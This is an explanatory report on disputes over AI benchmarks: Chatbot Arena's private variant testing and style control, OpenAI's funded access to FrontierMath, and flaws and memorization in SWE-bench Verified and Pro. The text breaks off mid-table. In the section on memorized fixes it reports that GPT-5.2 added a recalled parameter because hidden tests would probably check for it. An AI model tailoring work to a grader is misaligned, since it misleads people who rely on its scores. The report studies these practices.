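The researchers estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download but whose licenses may restrict their use, together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. Arena replied that open models accounted for 40.9% and that the researchers had left out models such as Llama. The paper's two open categories add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure, so the two sides mainly disagree about whether Llama models should count as open when judging who benefits.

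Companies also collect more data by testing more private variants. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

Arena also shows some models to voters more often than others. The researchers found that each company's highest share of contests on any one day was 34% for both OpenAI and Google but 3.3% for the startup Reka. These figures exaggerate the usual difference, because each comes from the most favorable day in a sample of 100 to 200 contests. OpenAI's figure, for example, is 34 of 100 contests on February 28, 2025, the day after it released GPT-4.5. Arena says it shows the best models more often, whichever company made them, to make the site better for users.

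To find out whether Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model. The length of training was the same for each, but the share of examples from Arena was 0%, 30% or 70%. They tested the versions on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site, using GPT-4o to judge each answer against one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
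|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes, so the result does not show that a model would gain as much on Arena itself. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the site's rankings. But that correlation comes from comparing existing models, and it may weaken when a developer trains a model on this kind of question.

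The researchers conclude from the flat MMLU scores that the gains are specific to Arena. MMLU is a poor test of this, since a model could become much better at answering open-ended questions without learning more of the facts tested in a multiple-choice exam. A second set of open-ended questions from a different source would have been more informative. Still, the experiment makes it plausible that Arena data is a real advantage, especially since 7.3% of the questions that Cohere's models received in December 2024 came up again word for word in January 2025.

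### Models that leave the site

Arena had officially retired 47 models, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, averaging ten or fewer contests over seven weeks in March and April 2025. These included 80% of proprietary models and almost 90% of open ones.

Retiring models can distort the scores of those that remain, because the prompts change over time. The share of prompts not in English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that was good at Russian but left the site early would keep a score based mostly on English. In a simulation with four invented models and two types of task, the researchers gave model B a 90% chance of beating model D on the first type and a 20% chance on the second. They then shifted the prompts toward the second type. When D left halfway through, the final ranking differed from the ranking when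 all four stayed.

The simulation shows that this can happen, but not how often, because the researchers chose win rates that reverse between tasks. Real models that are good at one kind of question tend to be good at others, which would make the distortion smaller.

### What the best of 27 gains

Suppose a company enters 27 identical copies of a model. Their measured scores will differ only by luck. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. After about 1,200 votes, a model's score has a standard error of 10 points, so the top-scoring copy will on average score about 20 points too high. This is almost as much as the 22 points between the four leading companies in March 2026. After 3,000 votes, the expected error falls to 13 points.

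Singh and colleagues tried this on the site with two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena objected that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped. If these are 95% margins, two identical copies should differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But a company that could discard the lower score would still have moved up four places by luck.

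The researchers also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release. The two versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. That gap is a little over twice its standard error, so it probably reflects a real difference in how voters rated them.

For larger numbers of variants, the researchers relied on simulation, and their paper gives two incompatible results. According to a summary box, testing ten variants raises the best score by about 100 points. According to the main text and the appendix describing the simulation, testing 20 variants raises it by about 50. The paper's method supports the 50-point figure. The 100-point figure is probably left over from an earlier draft, because Arena's reply criticizes an "original plot" with gains of more than 100 points.

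Even that figure depends on an assumption about how widely the variants' scores are spread. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies that their measured scores have a standard deviation of about 27 points, far more than chance alone would produce after 3,000 votes. Arena complained that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. It calculated a gain of about 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The paper's appendix gives 17.7 points for 50 identical copies, but it uses an approximation that overestimates the gain for so few copies, and the exact expectation is about 14 points. The two sides' estimates are therefore fairly close for identical variants, and most of their dispute is about variants that differ.

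Companies have no reason to enter identical copies, so the second case is more realistic. If the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, the appendix's example value, and each variant receives 3,000 votes, the winner will score about 42 points above the average variant. About 38 of those points reflect a real and lasting preference among voters, and the other 4 are luck.

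The researchers call the whole gain a bias and stress that it never disappears. Arena replied that any sizable gain "has to come from substantial model improvements" and that a good benchmark should help people find the best model. If Arena votes measure what users need, Arena has the better argument, and private testing is ordinary product development. But if the votes partly measure charm, a company with 27 attempts can pick its most charming variant, an advantage over a competitor with one attempt. Nobody outside Meta and Arena knows how much Meta's variants differed.

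Arena is also right that the part due to luck shrinks as new votes arrive. If the best of 27 copies has 1,000 votes and a score 22 points too high, another 2,000 votes will reduce the error to about 7 points, and another 10,000 to about 2, even if the old votes still count. But the error is largest on the day of release, when the company announces its ranking and journalists report it.

In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, found Arena's first response disappointing. The site had stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Willison thought this missed the point, because the company can decide which model to release after seeing all the scores. He asked for a footnote beside each leading model giving the number of variants its developer had tested and their scores.

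### Style control

There was already evidence that voters reward more than correct answers. In 2024 users wondered why OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. The site's own researchers investigated, and Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced a correction called style control. It adds the style of the two answers to the Bradley-Terry formula:

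P(*A* beats *B*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*β*_A − *β*_B + *γz*)).

Here *z* is the difference in style between the answers, and *γ* is the strength of voters' preference for that style. The calculation estimates both *γ* and the models' strengths from the votes. If voters like long answers, *γ* accounts for that advantage, so the models' scores exclude it.

For length, *z* is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. A difference of 20 tokens (pieces of words) therefore gives a *z* of 0.02 when the answers have 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 when they have 40 and 20. The researchers did the same for the number of headings, bold passages and lists. Length had by far the largest effect.

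After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and xAI's Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place with OpenAI's best chat model, and Llama 3.1 405B climbed to third. The models and votes were the same, so the whole change came from the metric.

Style control can also overcorrect. People may prefer longer answers because they contain more useful information, such as the steps of a calculation. In that case, the correction takes away credit the model earned. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say they hope to run randomized trials to measure the effects of length and formatting.

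The correction also covers only the features that someone thought to include. Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emojis and sentiment in April 2025, the month of the Maverick episode, after observing in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* that recent models had become more emotionally expressive. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that the preference for lists, links, bold text and emojis extends beyond Arena, and that biased data making up less than 1% of the training data was enough to introduce a significant bias. Companies that train their models on human preferences could therefore give them such habits unintentionally.

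Doubts about the ranking persisted. The Decoder reported AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's complaint that small models with little knowledge of the world appeared near the top, while Claude 3.5, which he considered one of the best for everyday use, ranked much lower. In April 2025, Willison noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked 20th on Arena but was the most used model of the month on OpenRouter, a marketplace for programmers. A high Arena score was therefore a poor guide to what OpenRouter's customers would choose. This does not prove that Arena's ranking was wrong, because programmers want different things from a model than visitors to a chat site do, and a single large customer can shift OpenRouter's figures.

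Arena has continued to adjust for style, with exceptions. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena returned its search leaderboard to ordinary Bradley-Terry scores in August 2025 because style had different effects there. In May 2026 it used its style-adjustment technique to adjust for two other biases in votes from conversations that began with a single model. Voters favored the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if their own company's model had written the earlier replies.

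### Arena's rules and business today

Arena's current rules, set out in the April 30, 2026 version of its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, would not allow Meta to repeat the Maverick entry. Arena lists only models the public can use. A company may receive a score shortly before a model's general release, but it must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical and make the model public within two weeks. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it has tested the public version.

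The rules on private testing have changed less. Singh and colleagues made five recommendations, and Arena has adopted one of them fully.

| Singh and colleagues' recommendation | Arena's current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all private variants | Arena shares them privately with the developer, which can also withdraw a variant during testing |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No limit except the site's capacity |
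| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No quotas; Arena may retire models that are unavailable, outdated or worse than cheaper ones |
| Choose pairs of models so as to reduce uncertainty fastest | Public models usually have equal chances, but new and leading ones may appear more often |
| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

Since July 2025, Arena has given less weight to contests between models that appear often, to keep unequal exposure from biasing the scores. This widened the margins of error and produced more ties. In the same month, it tightened its limits on repeated questions, a step that discards about 10% of votes. Neither change affects how much data each company receives, and Arena still gives developers the conversations from their private tests to help them improve their models.

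It also marks the score of a privately tested model as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on it after release, which directly addresses the role of luck in a launch-day score. The rule is broader than the one in LMArena's 2025 policy, which applied only if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel. But it is less precise, because it requires only "enough" new votes, whereas Arena had planned to require 2,000 in its reply to the researchers. A model now needs at least 1,000 votes to be listed, while the 2025 policy normally required 3,000 unless the ranking was clear earlier. The label does not show whether the company tested two variants or 40.

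During this dispute, the academic project became a business. The team announced the company in April 2025 and promised that LMArena would "stay neutral, open, and accessible to everyone." In May it raised $100 million from investors led by the venture capital firm a16z and UC Investments, which invests for the University of California, where the project began. In the funding announcement, LMArena wrote that commercial success should never compromise trust or good science. A partner at Lightspeed, another investor, called the site's data "an indispensable ingredient" in how leading labs improve their products, much the same point that Singh and colleagues had made as a criticism.

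In January 2026 Arena raised another $150 million. Its annualized revenue, which comes from paid evaluations, was then $30 million. By October that revenue had more than tripled, and Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, nearly twice its January valuation, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). The public rankings are still free, and Arena has published much of its data and code for outsiders to check. But only the developers receive the full results of private tests, so outsiders still cannot calculate how much a company gained by choosing its best variant.

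## FrontierMath and a test paid for by the company it measured

OpenAI is a customer of Arena, but it had a closer connection with FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark by Epoch AI. OpenAI had paid for the problems, owned them and had the solutions when it announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them. The previous best score was 2%. In April 2025, Epoch tested the public version of o3, which scored about 10%.

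### How FrontierMath works

Epoch introduced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The problems are original, and Epoch has kept all but twelve private to prevent contamination. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. In Epoch's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath*, teams of people attempted a small sample of the problems, and the average team solved 19%.

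According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones for advanced graduate students. Tier 4, which Epoch added in 2025, is research-level mathematics. Tiers 1 to 3 are scored separately from Tier 4, so "a FrontierMath score" can refer to either.

Grading is automatic and covers only the final answer. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a model can reason at length and run Python code before submitting a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number or a formula. It gets one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise. This makes the results objective and easy to check, but a model can earn the point by guessing or taking a shortcut. The mathematicians try to choose answers that are hard to guess. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) still questions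 whether such tests measure mathematical reasoning, because a model can also reach a correct answer by matching patterns.

### What OpenAI bought, and who knew

The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot version of FrontierMath. OpenAI then commissioned 300 problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. The contract gave OpenAI ownership of the problems and barred Epoch from publicly disclosing the company's involvement without permission. Epoch asked for permission before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but got it only shortly before OpenAI presented o3 on December 20. That day Epoch added a line to its FrontierMath paper thanking OpenAI for its "support," without mentioning that OpenAI had the problems and solutions.

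In January 2025 meemi, a user of the forum LessWrong, published *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* and pointed out that many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologized in the comments. He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing the funder or its access to the data, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. He added that OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train on the problems.

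Epoch also admitted in its clarification that it had told only some of the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work, although the contract had allowed it to tell them all. It promised to inform all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start, and to disclose both publicly.

The parties also gave a confusing account of the safeguard against contamination. Besiroglu referred to a held-out set that OpenAI had not seen. But Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote that his team was still developing the set, and that Epoch could not vouch for o3's 25% score until it had tested the model independently. Epoch then disclosed in its clarification that OpenAI would receive the questions in the 50-problem held-out set, though not the solutions.

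Epoch later held out more of the harder problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* lists what OpenAI could see in early 2026, before Epoch corrected the benchmark:

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Private problems | 290 | 48 |
| OpenAI has the question and solution | 237 | 28 |
| OpenAI has only the question | 53 | 0 |
| OpenAI has neither | 0 | 20 |

Even without training on the questions, a company with access to them can test hundreds of small experimental models and keep the changes that raise the score. Competitors could not do this, because Epoch needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with them. Nat McAleese of OpenAI denied that the company had used the data "to guide the development of o1 or o3, at all." One commenter on meemi's post found the denial believable because the mathematicians had started writing problems only around September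 2024, about three months before the o3 announcement.

### Why o3 scored 25% and then 10%

Epoch AI took no part in OpenAI's test and offers several possible reasons for the difference. One is that OpenAI used a set of 180 problems, while Epoch's later set had 290. This probably cannot explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on the first set is 45 correct answers. If the second set contained the same 180 problems, those 45 answers would have given o3 more than 15%, even if it had failed every new problem.

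The released o3 was also a different model from the December version, as OpenAI confirmed to the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December one on another benchmark. The foundation said the released versions used less computing power. No external evaluator had run the December version on FrontierMath, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the drop these differences account for.

There is better evidence that computing power mattered. When OpenAI announced the 25%, it said it had given o3 a very large amount of computing power per problem, and its chart also showed a lower score close to Epoch's later result. At the time, Epoch gave models about a tenth of the token budget it allows today. It raised the limit to a million tokens in November 2025 because models were running out of tokens more often.

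Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* reports that GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 with one attempt, and 46% at least once in 32 attempts. Repeated attempts thus raised its score by about 60%, while o3 would have needed an increase of 150% to get from 10% to 25%. The 60% figure also overstates the benefit of repetition, because a model that tries 32 times still has to recognize its correct answer. But a weaker model might gain proportionally more, and OpenAI may have used a better harness as well as more attempts. Epoch could not reproduce OpenAI's results for the smaller o3-mini either. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* puts OpenAI's best figure for that model at 32% and quotes Epoch as saying it lacked "full insight into their methods."

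The most serious possibility is that OpenAI trained o3 on the test. Nobody has produced direct evidence of this, and Glazer said he believed the score was legitimate. The released model's low score is also some evidence against it, because memorized answers would have helped in Epoch's test too. But the released model was different, and the held-out set did not exist in time to check the December result. The evidence favors extra computing and a different model as explanations for the gap between the two scores, but it doesn't rule out some benefit from access to the problems.

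Whatever the cause, the announcement made the available models look more capable than they were. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* reports that by September 2025, nine months after the announcement, no model had reached 25% in Epoch's own tests. GPT-5 came closest at 24.83%, and o3 ranked fifth.

The announcement also changed how much progress there seemed to be in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a starting score of 2%, with a note that it was 24% after o3, and a year-end score of 40.7%. The gain for the year was therefore about 39 points, or about 17 if the starting point includes OpenAI's result.

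### From 38% to 98%

By early 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro was solving 50% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 38% of those in Tier 4. In May, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released the results of the full review on June 12. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

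The errors had gone uncorrected for a year and a half, probably in part because the problems were secret. Outside mathematicians could not check them the way FutureHouse had checked the published questions of Humanity's Last Exam. AI models that could find such errors were also less available earlier.

In September OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, or 40 of its 41 private problems. This is 60 points above GPT-5.4 Pro's score on the old version, where it solved 18 of 48 problems, but the corrections account for part of the difference. Epoch later corrected 12 of those 48 problems and removed seven. If GPT-5.4 Pro had answered all 12 correctly without getting credit, and had solved none of the seven, it would have scored 30 out of 41 on the new version, or 73%. That is the most the corrections could have raised its score, so they cannot explain at least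 24 points of the difference.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives a score of 94% for September 2026, compared with his own forecast of 32% for the end of the year. This is unlikely to be a Tier 4 score, because 38 correct answers out of 41 would round to 93% and 39 would round to 95%. The score can't come from the old version either if a third of its problems had fatal errors, so it most likely refers to the corrected Tiers 1 to 3.

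Held-out problems give some indication of whether OpenAI's access helped its later models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight Tier 4 problems in at least one of two runs, including five of the 20 that OpenAI had never received. In Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems OpenAI had solutions for and 42% of the held-out problems. In Tier 4, the figures were 25% and 55%. Neither difference is statistically significant. Tier 4 is the cleaner comparison because Epoch withheld both the questions and the solutions, and it shows no advantage from access.

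Astra's total score is almost enough to answer the question. If Epoch kept the same problems held out in the corrected version, at least 13 of the 20 remain, and Astra missed at most one of them. The same reasoning is weaker for a score of 94% on Tiers 1 to 3, where OpenAI had all the questions and could have had people solve them.

Competitors without this access also do well. In OpenAI's own table, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 both score 87.8% on the corrected Tier 4. Before the correction, a Google system solved 23 of the 48 problems, more than GPT-5.4 Pro. According to *AI co-mathematician* (2026), Epoch staff entered the problems themselves and the developers could not see them, although the system had no limit on computing. These results don't rule out contamination, since any company that runs a model on its own servers could in principle save the questions. But they make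 it very unlikely that high scores on FrontierMath depend on OpenAI's arrangement.

Other kinds of tests also point to a real improvement. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) had 30 experts grade complete solutions to ten research problems. GPT-6 Astra answered seven correctly, two more than OpenAI's model had in the previous round. Harder tests remain, however. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models 68 unsolved problems and a budget of $300 for each. Astra solved 3% of the problems, and the other models solved none.

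None of this settles the original dispute. Models could solve almost all of Tier 4 in 2026, but that is weak evidence of how one version of o3 performed in December 2024, and no outsider has reproduced OpenAI's 25% result with that version.

### Whether anyone else would have paid

Epoch defends the arrangement by saying that a test of this quality is expensive to make. It says it approached several potential funders before reaching an agreement with OpenAI. A commenter on meemi's post estimated the cost at $400,000 to $2 million, based partly on job advertisements that offered mathematicians $300 to $1,000 per problem. Few university groups could afford that for a benchmark that might be saturated within two years.

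But Epoch had other sources of money. Epoch AI's *Support us* page lists a grant of $4.1 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in April 2024, several months before the benchmark came out, and another $70,000 in March 2025 to improve FrontierMath. The larger grant suggests that charitable funding on the necessary scale was possible, but it was for Epoch's general work, so it doesn't show that a donor would have paid for the test.

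Even if only an AI company would pay for the benchmark, the company did not have to own the questions, receive the solutions or keep its role secret. Several critics on LessWrong objected mainly to the secrecy, and some mathematicians might have refused to take part if they had known about the company's role. Company money is also common elsewhere. The ARC Prize Foundation, for example, accepts donations from AI laboratories.

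Branford and Kraft go further and argue that deals like this one invalidate "the very idea of AI evaluation." In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer argued that a company racing to dominate a market might mislead the public because people only have to believe an exaggerated score until the company is far enough ahead. He also dismissed the held-out set, because OpenAI could pay mathematicians to solve any question it owned, and predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch test o3 independently.

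Romer's criticism of the held-out set was sound, and the 20 Tier 4 problems that Epoch later withheld entirely are a better safeguard. His prediction was wrong, at least for the released model. Epoch tested o3 and published a score less than half of what OpenAI, its funder, had announced. At the time, OpenAI was still commissioning new problems from Epoch. A few months later, xAI paid Epoch to evaluate Grok 4. Epoch kept the right to publish whatever it found, and reported that the model had scored 2% on Tier 4, with technical errors on 8 of the 48 problems.

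## SWE-bench: coding tests that OpenAI endorsed and later abandoned

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, but Epoch AI wrote it. OpenAI was more directly involved in SWE-bench, a widely used test of programming ability. In August 2024 it released an improved version, SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard coding test across the industry. In February 2026 it advised other developers to drop Verified and use SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test from the data company Scale AI. In July it withdrew that advice. Both times, OpenAI published evidence that many of the abandoned test's tasks were faulty, and an Anthropic model held the top score on that test.

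### How a bug report becomes a test

Researchers released the original SWE-bench in 2023. They collected 2,294 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 open-source Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The projects' developers had already resolved every issue, so each came with a known fix and the tests they had written for it.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains the grading. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it was before the fix, and edits the code without seeing the tests. The benchmark then runs two groups of tests on the edited code. The first group, which fails on the old code and passes on the developers' fixed version, checks whether the model solved the problem. The second, which passes on both versions, checks whether the model broke anything that used to work. The model gets credit only if every test in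 both groups passes.

This method turns years of ordinary programming work into thousands of tasks. But the developers wrote their tests to check one particular fix, so the tests can reject a different fix that is just as good. In a task from the scikit-learn project, the issue describes a function that ignores a setting named "copy." The hidden test requires a warning that the setting is deprecated, in the exact words the developers chose in a discussion the model never sees.

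OpenAI used SWE-bench in its safety framework to track how well models could work on their own, so a test that underestimated them could lead OpenAI to miss a risk. Working with SWE-bench's developers, it had 93 programmers review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three programmers rated each task, and OpenAI discarded any task in which at least one of them found a serious problem, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. From the rest, OpenAI picked 500, including as many long ones as it could. Even so, the reviewers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take a programmer less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour.

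GPT-4o scored 16% on the original test and 33.2% on Verified with the same harness. OpenAI acknowledged that an easier mix of tasks may explain part of the increase. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the review had removed impossible tasks.

OpenAI's filter also removed some tasks that were possible. If every discarded task had been impossible, GPT-4o's score of 33.2% on the remaining third would amount to about 10.5% on the full test. Its actual score of 16% implies that it could solve roughly 8% of the discarded tasks. OpenAI had expected this and described the filter as probably "overzealous."

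### The standard coding score

ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner* based that claim on the model's score of 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max had scored 77.9%, or 15 fewer tasks, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 76.2%.

Leads of that size can depend on which tasks a company runs. OpenAI tested two earlier models on 477 tasks. A model that scored 75% on those could score anywhere from about 71.5% to 76% on the full set, depending on how it did on the other 23. The real effect was probably much smaller, because OpenAI had not left those tasks out for being difficult.

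Ganhotra (2026) writes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that Verified scores also became common in sales decks and executive briefings. He cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model.

### What OpenAI found in Verified

By early 2026 progress on Verified had slowed. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked the problems they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

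In 49 of the 82, the tests required details that the issue never mentioned. For example, a user of Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, had asked for its diagram generator to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix included a new function named "get_annotation," and their tests import that function by name. If a model solves the problem with a differently named function, the import causes an error and the model fails the task before the tests check any of its work.

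In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features not requested in the issue. One concerns SymPy, a mathematics library with a function that solves equations of the form *x*ⁿ = *a* (mod *p*), where *x*ⁿ and *a* must leave the same remainder on division by *p*. If *a* is a multiple of *p*, then *x* = 0 is a solution, but the function left it out. The task describes only this bug, but the tests also cover two other issues that SymPy's developers resolved in the same change. Models often fixed the bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues. The last seven tasks had various other problems.

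All of these tasks had passed the 2024 review, in which one reviewer's objection was enough to remove a task. The reviewers may not have known the projects beforehand, and a test that requires a particular function name can look reasonable to someone who has just read the fix.

The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that a strong model kept failing, where bad tasks would be concentrated. The 82 bad tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. That is a minimum, because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks, but it is well above the earlier error rate estimate of 5–10% in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*.

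A model that failed all 82 flawed tasks and solved everything else would score 83.6%. Opus 4.5 scored 80.9%, about 13 tasks short of that. On this reading, Verified was nearly saturated, and further gains would be weak evidence of better programming skill.

But models later exceeded the apparent ceiling of 83.6%. Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5 in June, according to a table of system-card results from R&D World (2026). A model that scores 95.5% fails about 22 tasks, so Mythos 5 must have passed at least 59 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers had found "extremely difficult or impossible." It may have memorized the fixes, or guessed what the tests required from the style of the surrounding code, which is a real skill but not the one the benchmark is supposed to measure. The reviewers may also have been too pessimistic about some tasks.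 Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right because, as Ganhotra points out, OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks.

Uncertainty about the highest achievable score also makes it hard to say how fast models are improving. In a comment on *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, a LessWrong reader converted Verified scores into 50% time horizons, meaning the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model can complete half the time. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had scored 80.8%, which converted to six hours. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, which converted to 34 hours. The commenter had never published the method because the results "could really be anything" while the highest achievable score was unknown.

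### Memorized fixes

SWE-bench takes its tasks from some of the most widely used Python projects, and OpenAI had warned in 2024 that models were likely to have seen these tasks. Ganhotra cites evidence of the same problem in older coding tests. A 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan found that models did far better on the problems most similar to their training data than on the least similar. Part of that difference could come from familiarity with common kinds of problem, which also helps human programmers.

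The evidence for Verified is more direct. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. They were worth 6.2 points, about twice the gap between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The tests for one of these tasks, from the web framework Django, require a parameter named "edit_only" that the issue does not specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of Django and added it because hidden tests would probably check for it.

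OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task in Verified. GPT-5 could see the solution and had 15 turns to draw details out of each model. For the strongest cases, a judge model checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix to Django's login code. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a comment that a fix to the astronomy library Astropy had deleted. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash recited the details of the task's description and fix.

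These examples show that all three companies' models had seen some of the answers. They are weaker evidence of how much this raised scores, because OpenAI did not report the share of tasks each model had memorized, and a model that recalls a fix after persistent questioning may not recall it while working on the task. The "edit_only" case is stronger evidence because the model used its memory during the task.

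Anthropic tried to measure how much memorization affected its own models' scores. According to *SWE-bench*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, a Claude-based auditor estimated the probability that each solution came from memory. If any model's solution looked suspicious, Anthropic dropped that problem for every model. At its standard threshold, this removed 8–15% of the problems and narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. The original lead on Verified was 13.1 points, so at least 9.6 remained.

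This is fairly good evidence that the new model was a better programmer, and it counts against OpenAI's view that gains on Verified had stopped being meaningful. But Anthropic used its own model to check its own models, and the auditor mainly looked for copied code and distinctive comments. It could easily miss a solution like GPT-5.2's, which depended on remembering just one name.

### Scale AI's replacement

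SWE-Bench Pro was already five months old when OpenAI recommended it. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) had predicted that Verified would become less useful within six to twelve months. The Scale AI team excluded trivial edits from Pro, whereas 161 of Verified's 500 tasks require changing only one or two lines. Pro's reference solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files.

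The team tried to prevent contamination by taking its public tasks from projects with "copyleft" licenses, which can require anyone who distributes a modified version to share the code on the same terms. It hoped this would deter AI companies from training on them. It also bought private code from startups. Of the 1,865 tasks, 731 are public, 276 come from the startups' code and 858 are held back to detect overfitting later. GPT-5 scored 23.3% on the public tasks and 14.9% on the private ones, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% and 17.8%. Memorization could explain the drop, but so could the difficulty of unfamiliar commercial software.

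To avoid the "get_annotation" problem, people at Scale AI added a list of requirements to each task and, where the tests needed them, the names of functions. According to the paper's revised version, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting solved 25.9% of the public tasks with these additions and 8.4% with only the problem statement. Deng and colleagues conclude that the tests accept only a narrow set of solutions and that the extra detail keeps them fair. They also concede that real problems can have correct solutions that the tests reject and, in the first version of the paper, that the additions may make the tasks too prescriptive.

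OpenAI recommended Pro because it seemed less contaminated. The same questioning method had found fewer and milder cases of memorization, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. The February post does not describe a review of Pro's tests comparable to the one that had just discredited Verified.

### From 23.3% to 80.3%

Scores on Pro's public tasks then rose in eight months from 23.3% (GPT-5, September 2025) to 80.3% (Claude Mythos 5, June 2026).

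The starting point was low partly because of the test conditions. In their revised paper, Deng and colleagues list two sets of results for some of the same models, one with a spending limit of $2 per task and the other, in the main table, with no stated limit.

| Model | With a $2 limit | Main table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | 23.3% | not shown |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 25.9% | 41.8% |
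| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 42.7% |

The limit also changed which model scored higher. GPT-5 led Sonnet 4 by eight points with the limit but trailed by one point in the main table. Measured from GPT-5's 41.8%, the rise to 80.3% is 38.5 points instead of 57, so about a third of the apparent progress came from giving the first model more resources. The remaining gain is large, though Anthropic's harness may account for some of it.

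In July 2026 OpenAI published a second audit in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter examined all 731 public tasks and flagged 286, which then went through two separate reviews. In one review, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers assessed each task.

| | Verified | Pro |
|---|---|---|
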